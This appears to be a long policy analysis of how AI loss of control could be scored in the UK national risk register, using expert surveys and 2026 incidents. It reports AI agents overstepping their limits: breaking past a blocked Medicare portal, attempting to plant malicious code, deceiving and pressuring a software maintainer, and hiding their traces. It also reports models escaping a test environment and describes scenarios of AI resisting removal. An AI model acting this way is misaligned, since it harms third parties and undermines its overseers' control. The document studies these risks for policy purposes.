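| Registers of 2023 and 2025 | Slow social and economic change | No entry |
| Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | Slow change and attacker's tool, with some discussion of biased or faulty outputs | Not in the AI chapter |
| Guide to the 2026 register | Attacker's tool, slow change and a source of reliance on vulnerable systems | No entry named |
| Science department's AI risk register | The full range of AI risks | Included |
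| Measures of October 2026 | Attacker's tool and autonomous agents | Included |

### AI in other countries' assessments

Several other countries' public assessments are too old or too narrow to show how their governments see the risks from today's AI. Dutch experts scored their scenarios before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so attackers now have tools the experts had never seen. Norway's scenarios date from 2019, and Canada's first National Risk Profile covered only natural hazards. New Zealand's register might cover AI, but it is classified.

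The Swiss and Dutch methods could both account for attackers' use of AI. AI can reduce the knowledge, people and preparation time an attack requires, which would raise its feasibility score on the Swiss scale. If experts raised an attack's feasibility from 3 to 4 and left intent and ability at 4, its plausibility index would rise from 3.5 to 4. Dutch experts could decide that an attack had become more conceivable and move it up a class, though that would imply a tenfold rise in likelihood.

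An AI system failure would be harder to score in either country, because experts would have very few past cases from which to estimate how often such failures happen.

The Netherlands would probably treat slow changes caused by AI, such as job losses, as creeping threats and give them no likelihood class, much as in the UK. Ireland also separates long-term risks from emergencies. Its government publishes an overview of strategic risks, which has included disruptive technology, and assesses civil emergencies in a separate document.

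The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, along with harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the code agree to assess all four. The code does not require national governments to include loss of control in the disaster risk summaries they send to the European Commission.

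## Whether loss of control is an attack, an accident or neither

To add loss of control to the UK's register, officials would first have to decide whether it is malicious or non-malicious. That choice determines which evidence they gather and whether they judge likelihood over two years or five. In a *loss of control*, one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and control is hard or impossible to regain. This definition doesn't specify the cause, which could be a terrorist's plan, a programming error or years of growing complacency.

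### A malfunction or a threat

The best-known international classification treats loss of control as close to an accident. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, along with invented facts, faulty code and misleading medical advice. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes it as "hypothesized", unlike the other malfunctions. The report also warns that AI agents could make malfunctions worse because people have less chance to intervene before the agents cause harm, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

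A British official who followed this classification would file loss of control as non-malicious. But "malfunction" describes some of these cases poorly. An AI system that pursues a goal nobody chose may have no broken part, unlike an electrical transformer that catches fire, and its operators may find that it works extremely well.

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, raised the same danger in October 2025 in a speech mainly about terrorists and hostile states, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025). He spoke of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (Insurance Journal, 2025). He said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. The Independent reported that British spies had already begun work on the problem.

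McCallum therefore included AI in a threat update while doubting that it would have the hostile intent that defines a threat in the British system. Its inclusion is weak evidence that the government considers loss of control malicious, since he called it a potential future risk and was not classifying it for the register. A better explanation for including it is that MI5 has long experience with opponents who hide their activities and change their methods when discovered. That experience could be useful against an AI system whether or not it intends harm.

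### Five routes to loss of control

The two classifications are easier to reconcile once the possible causes are separated. There are at least five:

- In a *runaway attack*, a person directs an AI system against a target and then can't stop it. A criminal gang might send an agent into one bank and find that it has gone on to others.
- In a *deliberate release*, a person sets a system loose knowing that nobody will be able to control it.
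- A system may pursue an *unintended goal*, which its developers and users never chose, and work around attempts to stop it.
- A *fault or mistaken instruction* may start a system on a harmful course that is too fast or too widespread for staff to halt.
- In a *gradual loss of oversight*, people hand over more decisions and check fewer of them, until they can no longer take them back.

An unintended goal can look much like a fault until somebody tries to correct it. If the system stops when an operator withdraws a mistaken instruction, the instruction was the problem, but if the system treats the correction as another obstacle to its goal, removing the original mistake is not enough.

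### Two incidents in 2026

Officials in Australia and the UK had to describe two incidents of this kind in 2026. In both, AI agents took harmful actions that no person had ordered. Neither incident was a loss of control by the definition above, because nothing suggests that the developers or testers would have struggled to stop the agents once they noticed.

In June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of the company's internal training and evaluation. It tried several Australian health and crime statistics sites, and when a Medicare data portal blocked it, it found a way in. *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case* (Grattan, 2026) reports that the information was general statistics, not personal data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models and retrieved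 some non-public data. OpenAI's security team searched back through billions of runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach.

The first people to handle the notice classed it as an ordinary security problem. OpenAI emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Cyber staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, then started confirming the weakness in their software. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

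The descriptions changed once ministers were involved. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for a review of the incident describe "mis-aligned activity" by a non-public model that resulted in a "cyber incident". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office later referred to "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" government websites. It also cites OpenAI's position that the incident was unintentional. OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had no authorisation for the access, and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

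None of these descriptions mentions a hostile person. Officials classed the event as a cyber incident, based on its effect, and classed its cause as misalignment, meaning the model did not act as its developers intended. The British register has no entry for a cyber incident caused by misalignment. Its cyber attack entries require an attacker, and its "digital resilience failure" entry is based on software that stopped working.

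The second incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff set seven models a hacking challenge in 122 runs, with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters turned off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no real-world harm and stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing the problem on 28 July, though the behaviour had started three days earlier.

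AISI declared a "security incident", but said the agents had not escaped from their test environment, because staff had given them internet access on purpose. It also distinguished between people who deliberately misuse a model and agents that take "unintended action beyond their authorised scope", and placed its own incident in the second group. By that account the incident was non-malicious in the register's sense, even though AISI called the agents' activity on the software platform "malicious". Security specialists often call code malicious because of what it does, regardless of intent. Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* used the word "attacks" for the same events.

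### Loss of control scored as an attack

To score an attack, officials would need to judge intent, capability and vulnerability over the next two years. This method suits a runaway attack fairly well, because officials can assess the intent of the person or state behind it. They also have regular evidence on capability, such as NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers AI-enabled threats up to 2028, about as far ahead as the register does.

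However, the attacker intends the attack and not the loss of control. Suppose, with invented figures, that a severe AI-driven attack has a 20% chance of happening within two years, and that the attackers would lose control of the system in one such attack in ten. The chance of a runaway attack is:

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%

The attack would score 4 and the runaway version 3. Intelligence about the attackers helps in estimating the first score, but the second depends on how the AI system behaves, which the attackers themselves may not know. The scores are also connected, because a state that expects to lose control of a weapon has a reason not to use it. Governments have had similar doubts about biological weapons, which can spread back to their own people.

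Whether officials class an event as an attack or an accident may depend on whether they look for intent to gain access or intent to cause harm. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American student, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It spread much faster than he had expected and disabled thousands of machines. When an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, it ruled that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but did not have to prove he intended the damage. If British officials applied the register's definition strictly, they would look for intended harm and might class the same event as an accident.

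A deliberate release is the clearest attack of the five, provided the person wants to do harm. In April 2023 an anonymous user told ChaosGPT, an agent built on OpenAI's models, to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted some messages on Twitter and did no damage. Since intent already exists, officials would concentrate on capability, including how many people can obtain a dangerous model. But somebody might release a system because they think AI should be free of human control, without wishing anyone harm. It is unclear from the register's definition whether knowingly risking harm counts as malicious.

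The attack form is hard to apply when an AI system pursues an unintended goal, because officials could enter the intent of the developer, the user or the system. The developer did not want the harm, and the user may have asked for something harmless, such as research on medical spending. If officials enter either person's intent as zero and multiply the three inputs, the likelihood is zero, however dangerous the system is.

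Entering the system's own "intent" would avoid that result. Officials could treat intent as a prediction of whether the system will keep taking steps towards a harmful outcome, without settling whether an AI system can intend anything. They may have better evidence for that prediction than they usually have about terrorists. AISI could read what its agents had done in all 122 runs, whereas intelligence officers rarely see a complete record of a plot.

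Even with that record, AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the exercise was fictional. An agent that deceives people only because it thinks they are imaginary poses a different danger from one that would deceive them anyway. The rating would also apply only to the models AISI had tested. To cover the next two years, officials would have to predict the goals of systems that nobody has trained yet.

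The case for using the attack form anyway is that such a system can respond to resistance as a human attacker would. When somebody publicly questioned the code that AISI's agent had submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A security planner would recognise this behaviour from human intruders and assume that a blocked agent will look for the next weakest point. Evidence on vulnerability also applies, because an agent uses the same flaws in a hospital's network as a criminal would. AISI warned that in several cases only an alert person had prevented its agents from succeeding.

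The two-year period also suits AI better than five years. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). That is a reason to use a short period for all risks that depend on fast-moving AI, whether they are attacks or faults, so it doesn't show that loss of control is an attack.

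The form is of little use for a fault or a gradual loss of oversight. Officials who used it would look for an enemy and could overlook the settings, supervision and test design that caused the problem. After its own incident, AISI chose remedies much like those an engineer might recommend after an industrial accident: tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

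### Loss of control scored as an accident

On the accident form, officials estimate how often an event happens over five years, or model the steps that lead to it in that period. Loss of control caused by a fault or mistaken instruction fits this form best. Nobody has recorded a full loss of control, so officials have no cases to count, but they can divide the scenario into steps. An operator gives a wrong instruction, monitoring fails to catch it, and staff can't halt the system before it does serious damage. Companies record how often their staff make such errors and how long staff take to notice them, and they can time a rehearsed shutdown.

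For an unintended goal, officials would probably begin with near misses, and AISI's figures show how difficult these are to use. Agents went beyond their instructions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. One of the ten runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the rates differ greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
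| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

An official who applied the 8% to next year's models would be using an average of very different systems. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The usual calculation for floods assumes independent events, so it would be unreliable here.

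The test conditions were also unusual. In some runs, a configuration error made the task appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its scope. Some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed, so the error does not explain every case. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside its tests.

OpenAI's review has the opposite problem, because the company searched billions of training and evaluation runs, and a few break-ins would give a tiny rate per run. Most of those runs presumably gave the agent no reason to break into anything. Officials could describe the same behaviour as fairly common or very rare, depending on which runs they count. It would be better to count incidents per year, as they do for floods, but that figure would rise with the number of agents in use and with how hard companies look for incidents.

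Better reporting would help with that. Australia's review recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, to be reported within a set time. The British government has similar plans for near misses. But the research needed to turn such reports into a likelihood is at an early stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, lists loss-of-control risk assessment among the topics scientists should work on.

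More reports would not solve the other difficulty, which is that a system may adapt to the measures against it. Suppose a hospital's network has 20 possible ways in, and each has a 5% chance of being open. A random fault that strikes one of them gets through 5% of the time. An agent that tries them all gets through unless every one is closed:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%

If engineers permanently seal ten of the 20, the danger from a random fault halves to 2.5%, but the agent still has a 40% chance of succeeding. An official who judged the hospital's defences by its record of ordinary faults would therefore greatly underestimate the risk from an agent that keeps searching. AISI's agents did keep searching, and AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and transgressive solutions.

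Defenders of the accident form can reply that officials already score a hazard that adapts. Viruses evolve in ways that let them evade vaccines, and bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, yet a pandemic counts as non-malicious and has a likelihood score. This is a good answer to the claim that adaptation alone makes a risk malicious. The causes of an unintended goal also lie mostly in training, testing and supervision, which are matters for engineers. The International AI Safety Report's classification supports the accident form too.

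The comparison has limits, though. A virus changes by chance over many generations and can't read health officials' plans, and officials usually have weeks or months to see what it is doing. An agent can respond to a particular person's objection within minutes, as AISI's did. The accident form is therefore reasonable for estimating how often a system will start to pursue an unintended goal, but much less so for estimating whether anyone can contain it.

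Classifying the deliberate routes to loss of control as accidents would leave out most of the useful evidence. In a runaway attack, the attacker loses control of the AI by accident, but whether the attack happens still depends on who wants to carry it out. A deliberate release is even less accidental, and officials would learn nothing from a record of software faults about the people who might attempt one.

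### Loss of control treated as a chronic risk

A gradual loss of oversight fits neither form well because it has no obvious date. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, called this "passive" loss of control. People might delegate decisions to systems that are too fast or complicated for them to check, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking. IISD notes that the 2026 edition lists risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, separately from malfunctions.

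Officials could follow such a trend without estimating the chance of any event. They might track how many decisions in hospitals or banks a person still reviews, how often reviewers overrule the system, and whether staff could still do the work without it. If reviewers approve everything, they may not really be overseeing the system.

AISI's incident includes a small example. Its staff had judged that the benefits of open internet access justified the risk with earlier models, and they did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The tests therefore continued without anyone deciding to accept the greater danger. The only monitoring that caught the problem was a general security system not designed for that purpose.

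The gradual weakening of oversight is the best argument for putting loss of control in the chronic category. Weak oversight makes every other route to loss of control more dangerous, since an agent with an unintended goal can do more damage if nobody is watching. A five-year likelihood score would not show that oversight had become a little worse each year.

Officials who treated loss of control only as a chronic risk would overlook the point at which it becomes an emergency. For example, a group of hospitals might gradually hand scheduling, ordering and drug dosing to AI agents and cut the staff who used to do this work. After years without problems, the agents might begin cancelling treatment one afternoon, and managers might discover that they can't switch them off without closing the hospitals. Ambulances would then need somewhere else to go within minutes, even though the causes had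 built up slowly.

Officials could score a specific event separately from the trend, as with heatwaves and climate change. For example, they could score a failed attempt to shut down an AI system that an essential service depends on.

The chronic method suits the other four routes poorly because they begin with an attack, a release, a change in a system's behaviour or an error. AISI's agents were active for only three days, so an official waiting for a trend would not have seen one before the incident was over.

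### The case for none of the three

No single category suits all five routes.

| Route | As an attack | As an accident | As a chronic risk | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway attack | Covers the attacker, but needs an extra step for losing control | Covers only the attacker's mistake | Misses the event | Attack |
| Deliberate release | Covers a person who wants to do harm | Leaves out the person | Misses the event | Attack |
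| Unintended goal | Has no human intent to assess | Covers how it begins, but not how the system responds to defences | Misses the event | None |
| Fault or mistaken instruction | Has no intent to assess | Covers each step, with few cases to count | Misses the event | Accident |
| Gradual loss of oversight | Has no intent to assess | Has no clear date | Covers the trend, but not a sudden failure | Chronic |

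The UK could write a separate entry for each route, as it does for deliberate and accidental blackouts, but officials would struggle to tell the routes apart because real incidents combine them. The Medicare breach began with a harmless request from a person. The agent then did something nobody intended, and OpenAI's supervision was weak enough that the company took almost two months to find out. An official could reasonably record the breach as an unintended goal or as a failure of oversight. Separate entries would also hide the total chance of losing control by any route.

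Filing the risk under one heading may also lead responders to use procedures that don't fit. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government had well-tested processes for malicious cyber activity, but that these were not designed to identify and respond to a novel incident of this kind. Because staff were unsure how novel the breach was, the government did not consider its wider implications early on. A process for accidents might have worked no better, since Services Australia's own systems had not broken down.

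The review also concluded that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of hazard, not only cyber incidents, and told the agencies responsible for each to reassess their risks. Another way to do without a category, then, would be to leave loss of control off the list and adjust the scores for blackouts, water failures and cyber attacks to allow for it. Each department would account for AI in the sector it knows best. But an AI system that spread across several sectors at once, as the Cabinet Office fears, would not fit under any single entry.

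A risk without a category also has no assessment period and no prescribed evidence, so officials can easily leave it unscored. That is a reason to use the existing forms where they fit, and they fit a runaway attack, a deliberate release and a fault well enough.

For an unintended goal, officials could use part of each form. They would use developers' tests and incident reports to estimate the chance that a system begins to pursue such a goal, as they would for an accident. They would then ask skilled testers to play the system's part, as they would for an attack, to estimate the chance that it gets past the people and barriers in its way if it does. If the first chance is 10% over two years and the second is 5%, the combined chance is 0.5%, a likelihood score of 2. Both figures must describe the same system, because a model capable enough to evade its operators may also be more likely to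 find a reason to do so during a difficult task.

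## Estimates that put loss of control on register scales

The British government has not published a score for loss of control, but researchers have produced estimates that can be compared with the scores in the national risk register. An Australian charity estimated both the likelihood and the severity of the risk, Apollo Research graded only the severity of possible scenarios, and a team from MIT and the University of Queensland asked experts about the chance of a global catastrophe.

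### The Australian study

In August 2025 the charity Good Ancestors, which campaigns for stronger AI safety policy, published a study that applied the UK's risk assessment method to AI in Australia. The study surveyed 64 experts from universities, law firms and AI labs, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, gives the wording and many of the results. In the study, loss of control means an AI lab losing control of a model, for example because the model copies itself, repeatedly improves itself or gets past containment measures. The experts estimated how likely each of five threats was to cause at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in economic costs) in Australia within five years. They then judged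 how severe the harm could be if it happened.

| Threat | Experts who thought moderate harm at least 55% likely | Experts who expected more than 40 deaths or A$200 million in costs if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% |

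The experts considered loss of control the least likely of the five threats but potentially the most severe. Fifty-four percent of them chose the top severity level, "catastrophic", which means more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs.

*AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) puts the likelihood of loss of control at 10–20%, the range British intelligence analysts call "highly unlikely". The experts surveyed seem to have chosen from the analysts' standard terms, so the range is probably just the width of one answer option. It understates how much the experts disagreed, since almost a fifth of them thought the harm more likely than not.

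The study also separates loss of control from "unauthorised agent actions", in which an agent competently pursues a goal its user did not intend. Good Ancestors gives the example of an agent that breaks into confidential databases when asked to do market research. Ten months later, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending did something very similar with the Australian Medicare portal. A register entry for AI systems that pursue unintended goals would have to cover parts of both threats, so its likelihood could be well above the 10–20% for loss of control alone.

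### The comparison with pandemics

The researchers concluded that losing control of AI is comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and impact. At first, this seems right on the British matrix. A 10–20% chance over five years scores 4 for likelihood and more than 1,000 deaths scores 5 for impact, the same scores British officials gave a pandemic in 2026.

However, the likelihood and the impact in the Australian study describe different events. The 10–20% is the chance of any harm above the "moderate" threshold. That threshold is much lower than its name suggests to a British reader, because nine deaths fall in band 2 of the UK's impact scale, labelled "limited". British officials estimate the chance of the severe scenario itself. If they scored infectious disease as the Australian experts scored AI, they would estimate the chance of an outbreak killing more than nine people within five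 years. Seasonal influenza alone makes that practically certain, so the score would be 5.

For a fair comparison, officials would need the chance of a *catastrophic* loss of control. If half of the cases that passed the lower threshold were catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe would be 5–10% over five years, which still scores 4. If only one in ten were, the chance would be 1–2%, which scores 3.

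The survey doesn't show which of these is closer to the experts' views. The experts were judging *potential* severity, so the 54% who chose "catastrophic" did not necessarily see a 54% chance of a catastrophe. Some experts may have described the worst case they could imagine instead of the most typical one.

The consequences are even less comparable. A pandemic as deadly as the one in the British scenario would kill roughly 340,000 Australians, while the experts could call a loss of control catastrophic if it killed as few as 1,001 people.

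Some of the severity figures may also be yearly totals. Australians for AI Safety puts the harm from access to dangerous capabilities at 200 to 1,000 deaths *per year*. British officials score the harm from a single emergency, and would probably treat a similar toll every year as a chronic risk.

The study is still useful evidence that many specialists took loss of control seriously enough for a register to consider it, but it doesn't establish that the risk belongs in the same box of the risk matrix as a pandemic.

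### Converting the estimate to two years

If British officials classed loss of control as malicious, they would judge its likelihood over two years instead of five. Assuming that the danger stays constant, the two ends of the Australian range become:

1 − 0.9^0.4 = 0.041, or 4.1%

1 − 0.8^0.4 = 0.085, or 8.5%

The border between scores of 3 and 4 is 5%, so the risk would fall to a 3 if the five-year estimate were below about 12%, and otherwise stay at 4. Assuming half of the harmful cases are catastrophic, the two-year chance of a catastrophic loss of control is 2–4%, and the whole range scores 3.

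The researchers also compared AI threats with attacks on infrastructure and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. British officials score those attacks over two years, but the researchers scored the AI threats over five, which makes the AI threats look relatively more likely than they are. For example, the researchers put the chance of harm from access to dangerous capabilities at 40–50% over five years, which scores 5. Over two years it would be 18–24%, which scores 4.

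A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for AI, because developers release more capable models every few months and companies give them more access to important systems. If the five-year chance is 15% and the rate doubles each year, the chance in the first two years is only 1.6%, compared with 6.3% at a constant rate, and the chance in the last two years is about 12%. The rate could also fall if developers found better ways to control their models. Officials would do better to ask experts about the next two years than to convert an old five-year figure.

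Experts' opinions can also change quickly. *AI and the Future of National Security*, published in September 2026 by the American security think tank IST, surveyed 111 national security professionals. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that many of them had revised their predictions in the previous few months. She expected that recent incidents involving loss of control of advanced models would have influenced the results if they had happened before the survey closed.

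LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the best known of these incidents, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Getting past containment is one of the mechanisms in Good Ancestors' definition of loss of control, but the incident would count towards the 10–20% only if it did enough harm in Australia. The Australian experts had given their estimates almost a year before the incident.

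### Grading scenarios by their cost

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025) estimates how severe a loss of control could be, but not how likely it is. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments, and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate the economic cost. For about half of these they used existing estimates of similar disasters, and for the rest they made their own rough calculations.

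They then sorted the scenarios into three grades:

- *Deviation* causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted threshold that US officials used in 2011 for a cyber attack on data.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

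Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Even the cheapest would cost about $30 billion, more than 20 times the American threshold, and the most expensive would cost about $550 trillion.

On the British scale, even the cheapest of these would score 5 for economic cost, the same as human extinction. Apollo's grades therefore separate outcomes that the register can't. But the grades don't show that a real loss of control would usually be so expensive, because people who write about the subject have little reason to describe a minor failure in detail. Stix and colleagues class real cases, such as an AI coding system that deleted a company's database against instructions, as deviations, not loss of control.

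Their chart resembles a risk matrix, with severity on one axis and persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop, on the other. However, they used the same cost estimate for both axes, so the second adds no information. A short disaster and a long one with the same total cost would appear at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and suggest that others could try measures of health or wellbeing.

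Officials may find the scenarios more useful than the grades. In one bounded scenario, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. British officials could adapt this into a reasonable worst-case scenario, with a set duration and a list of affected services, and then score it.

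Stix and colleagues argue that society is very likely to face a threat of loss of control eventually, but they give no probability for any scenario. Their claim has no time limit, so it can't be turned into a score for the next two or five years. Anyone scoring the risk would have to find the likelihood elsewhere.

### The chance of a global catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts for probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and participants estimated severity only for the risks they knew well.

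None of the 24 risks is called loss of control. The closest is AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

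The experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies continued as they were, and 9% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The experts' estimates for a related category, dangerous capabilities, were 21.5% and 12%. That category includes AI systems that spread by themselves, but also people who misuse AI to make weapons, so it is a poorer guide to loss of control.

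The table applies the British likelihood bands to the Australian and Delphi estimates, assuming a constant rate for the two-year figures.

| Estimate | Chance over five years | Score as an accident | Chance over two years | Score as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ancestors: at least moderate harm | 10–20% | 4 | 4.1–8.5% | 3 or 4 |
| Good Ancestors: catastrophic harm, if half of cases are catastrophic | 5–10% | 4 | 2.0–4.1% | 3 |
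| Saeri and colleagues: misalignment, current practices | 17% | 4 | 7.2% | 4 |
| Saeri and colleagues: misalignment, practical efforts | 9% | 4 | 3.7% | 3 |

Strangely, the Delphi experts assigned about the same chance to a global catastrophe as the Australian experts assigned to more than nine deaths or A$20 million in costs. This is partly because the Delphi study covered the whole world and a somewhat different risk. Saeri and colleagues also reported the average estimate, which a few very high answers can raise considerably.

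The definition of a catastrophe probably matters more. It treats a million deaths and $100 billion as equivalent, or $100,000 per death, whereas Swiss officials count each death as CHF 7.4 million. An expert who imagined a long failure of the world's payment systems could have expected a catastrophe without expecting anyone to die, so the 17% should not be read as the chance that misaligned AI kills a million people by 2030.

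British officials would also have to decide which of the two Delphi figures to use. They could score the risk under current practices, as they do for coastal flooding. The lower figure is harder to use because Saeri and colleagues did not specify the practical efforts it assumes, and each expert may have imagined different ones.

### How far to trust the experts

Nobody in either survey has a record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters did.

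Those forecasters' estimates are hard to compare with the Delphi results. Saeri and colleagues report that earlier forecasting exercises put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%, but those exercises defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths. They consider their own results consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". A tenfold error would change the likelihood score on a register, because each score covers roughly a fivefold range. If the 17% and 9% estimates were ten times too high, the true figures would score 3 and 2 instead of 4.

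The way participants were chosen may have raised the estimates. Some of the Delphi experts volunteered, and people worried about AI are probably more likely to do so. Participants also rated the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most. The two surveys are also not fully independent. Greg Sadler, lead author of the Australian study, co-authored the Delphi study, and Alexander Saeri, who led the Delphi study, contributed to the Australian one.

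The form of the question may also have affected the estimates, because people who divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put something in every box. Even with practical efforts to reduce the risks, the Delphi experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the risks were independent, that would imply at least a 71% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because they did not ask about the combined chance and the catastrophes are probably correlated. Still, if the tendency to fill every box accounts for a few points of each estimate, it makes a large difference to a figure of 9%.

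Saeri and colleagues reply that they needed specialists because general forecasters know too little to distinguish between 24 technical risks. A good forecasting record would also help little, since forecasters mostly earn one on events frequent enough to check, such as elections. Governments already accept similar evidence for other risks, as American officials did for cyber attacks in 2011. The Delphi experts also had three rounds to correct misunderstandings and consider one another's arguments.

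This is a good reason to ask specialists, but not to treat their average as a measured frequency. Experts can agree more after discussion without being more accurate. The Delphi experts still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were, and Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as a summary of belief.

Experts outside these surveys also disagree. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites this split as a reason to develop better methods. Among other things, it suggests estimating how likely each of the most promising ways of controlling AI is to work. Engineers could test parts of such an estimate, but they can't test an expert's overall impression this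 way.

Researchers could also start to build a track record. Good Ancestors' low threshold weakens the comparison with pandemics but makes the forecasts easier to check. By August 2030 it should be fairly clear whether unreliable agents, for example, have caused more than A$20 million of damage in Australia. Shorter forecasts, such as how many AI agents will break into outside systems in the next year, could be checked sooner. Experts who did well on these questions could still be wrong about a catastrophe, but officials would have some reason to give their estimates more weight.

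## What an entry's category decides, and proposals for AI

A likelihood score for loss of control is useful only if it changes what the UK prepares for. Preparation depends more on whether officials classify a risk as acute or chronic than on whether they classify it as an attack or an accident.

### What follows from an entry

The table shows how the government usually treats a risk in each category.

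| | Attack | Accident | Chronic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case scenario | Yes | Yes | No |
| Likelihood score | Over two years | Over five years | None |
| Publication | Most sensitive risks only as group averages | Mostly individual entries | General analysis |
| Local planners | Can use the classified scenario | Can use the classified scenario | Have no scenario to use |
| Capability checks | Yes | Yes | Only through the acute risks it makes worse |
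| Leadership in an emergency | Lead department or Cabinet Office | Lead department or Cabinet Office | Nobody named in advance |

Officials gather the worst-case scenarios for acute risks into a set of planning assumptions. In 2026 they assessed the government's readiness for these assumptions across 23 response capabilities, according to the Cabinet Office. They have also assessed how well local resilience forums could handle floods, fuel shortages, cyber attacks and other emergencies. The local assessments do not cover AI separately, so they would apply to an AI emergency only as far as it resembled an emergency they do cover.

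Officials also run exercises for some of the most serious risks. Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, ran over three main days and involved government departments, local forums, businesses and charities. The government also plans a national exercise on defending the country in a conflict, but does not appear to have announced one on AI loss of control.

An entry doesn't guarantee thorough preparation. Severe space weather has been on the register since 2011, according to the National Audit Office, yet 15 years later officials had done little to test sectors' plans for it.

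Classing a risk as an attack can change which department leads on it. For pathogens, the Home Office leads on attacks and the health department on pandemics. Classing a risk as an attack also makes secrecy more likely, although an AI developer's test results could be commercially confidential even if officials classed loss of control as an accident.

The label can also affect what support victims receive. The UK government has a support hub for victims and survivors of terrorism, but people injured by an AI system that nobody had directed would presumably not qualify for it, even if their injuries were the same.

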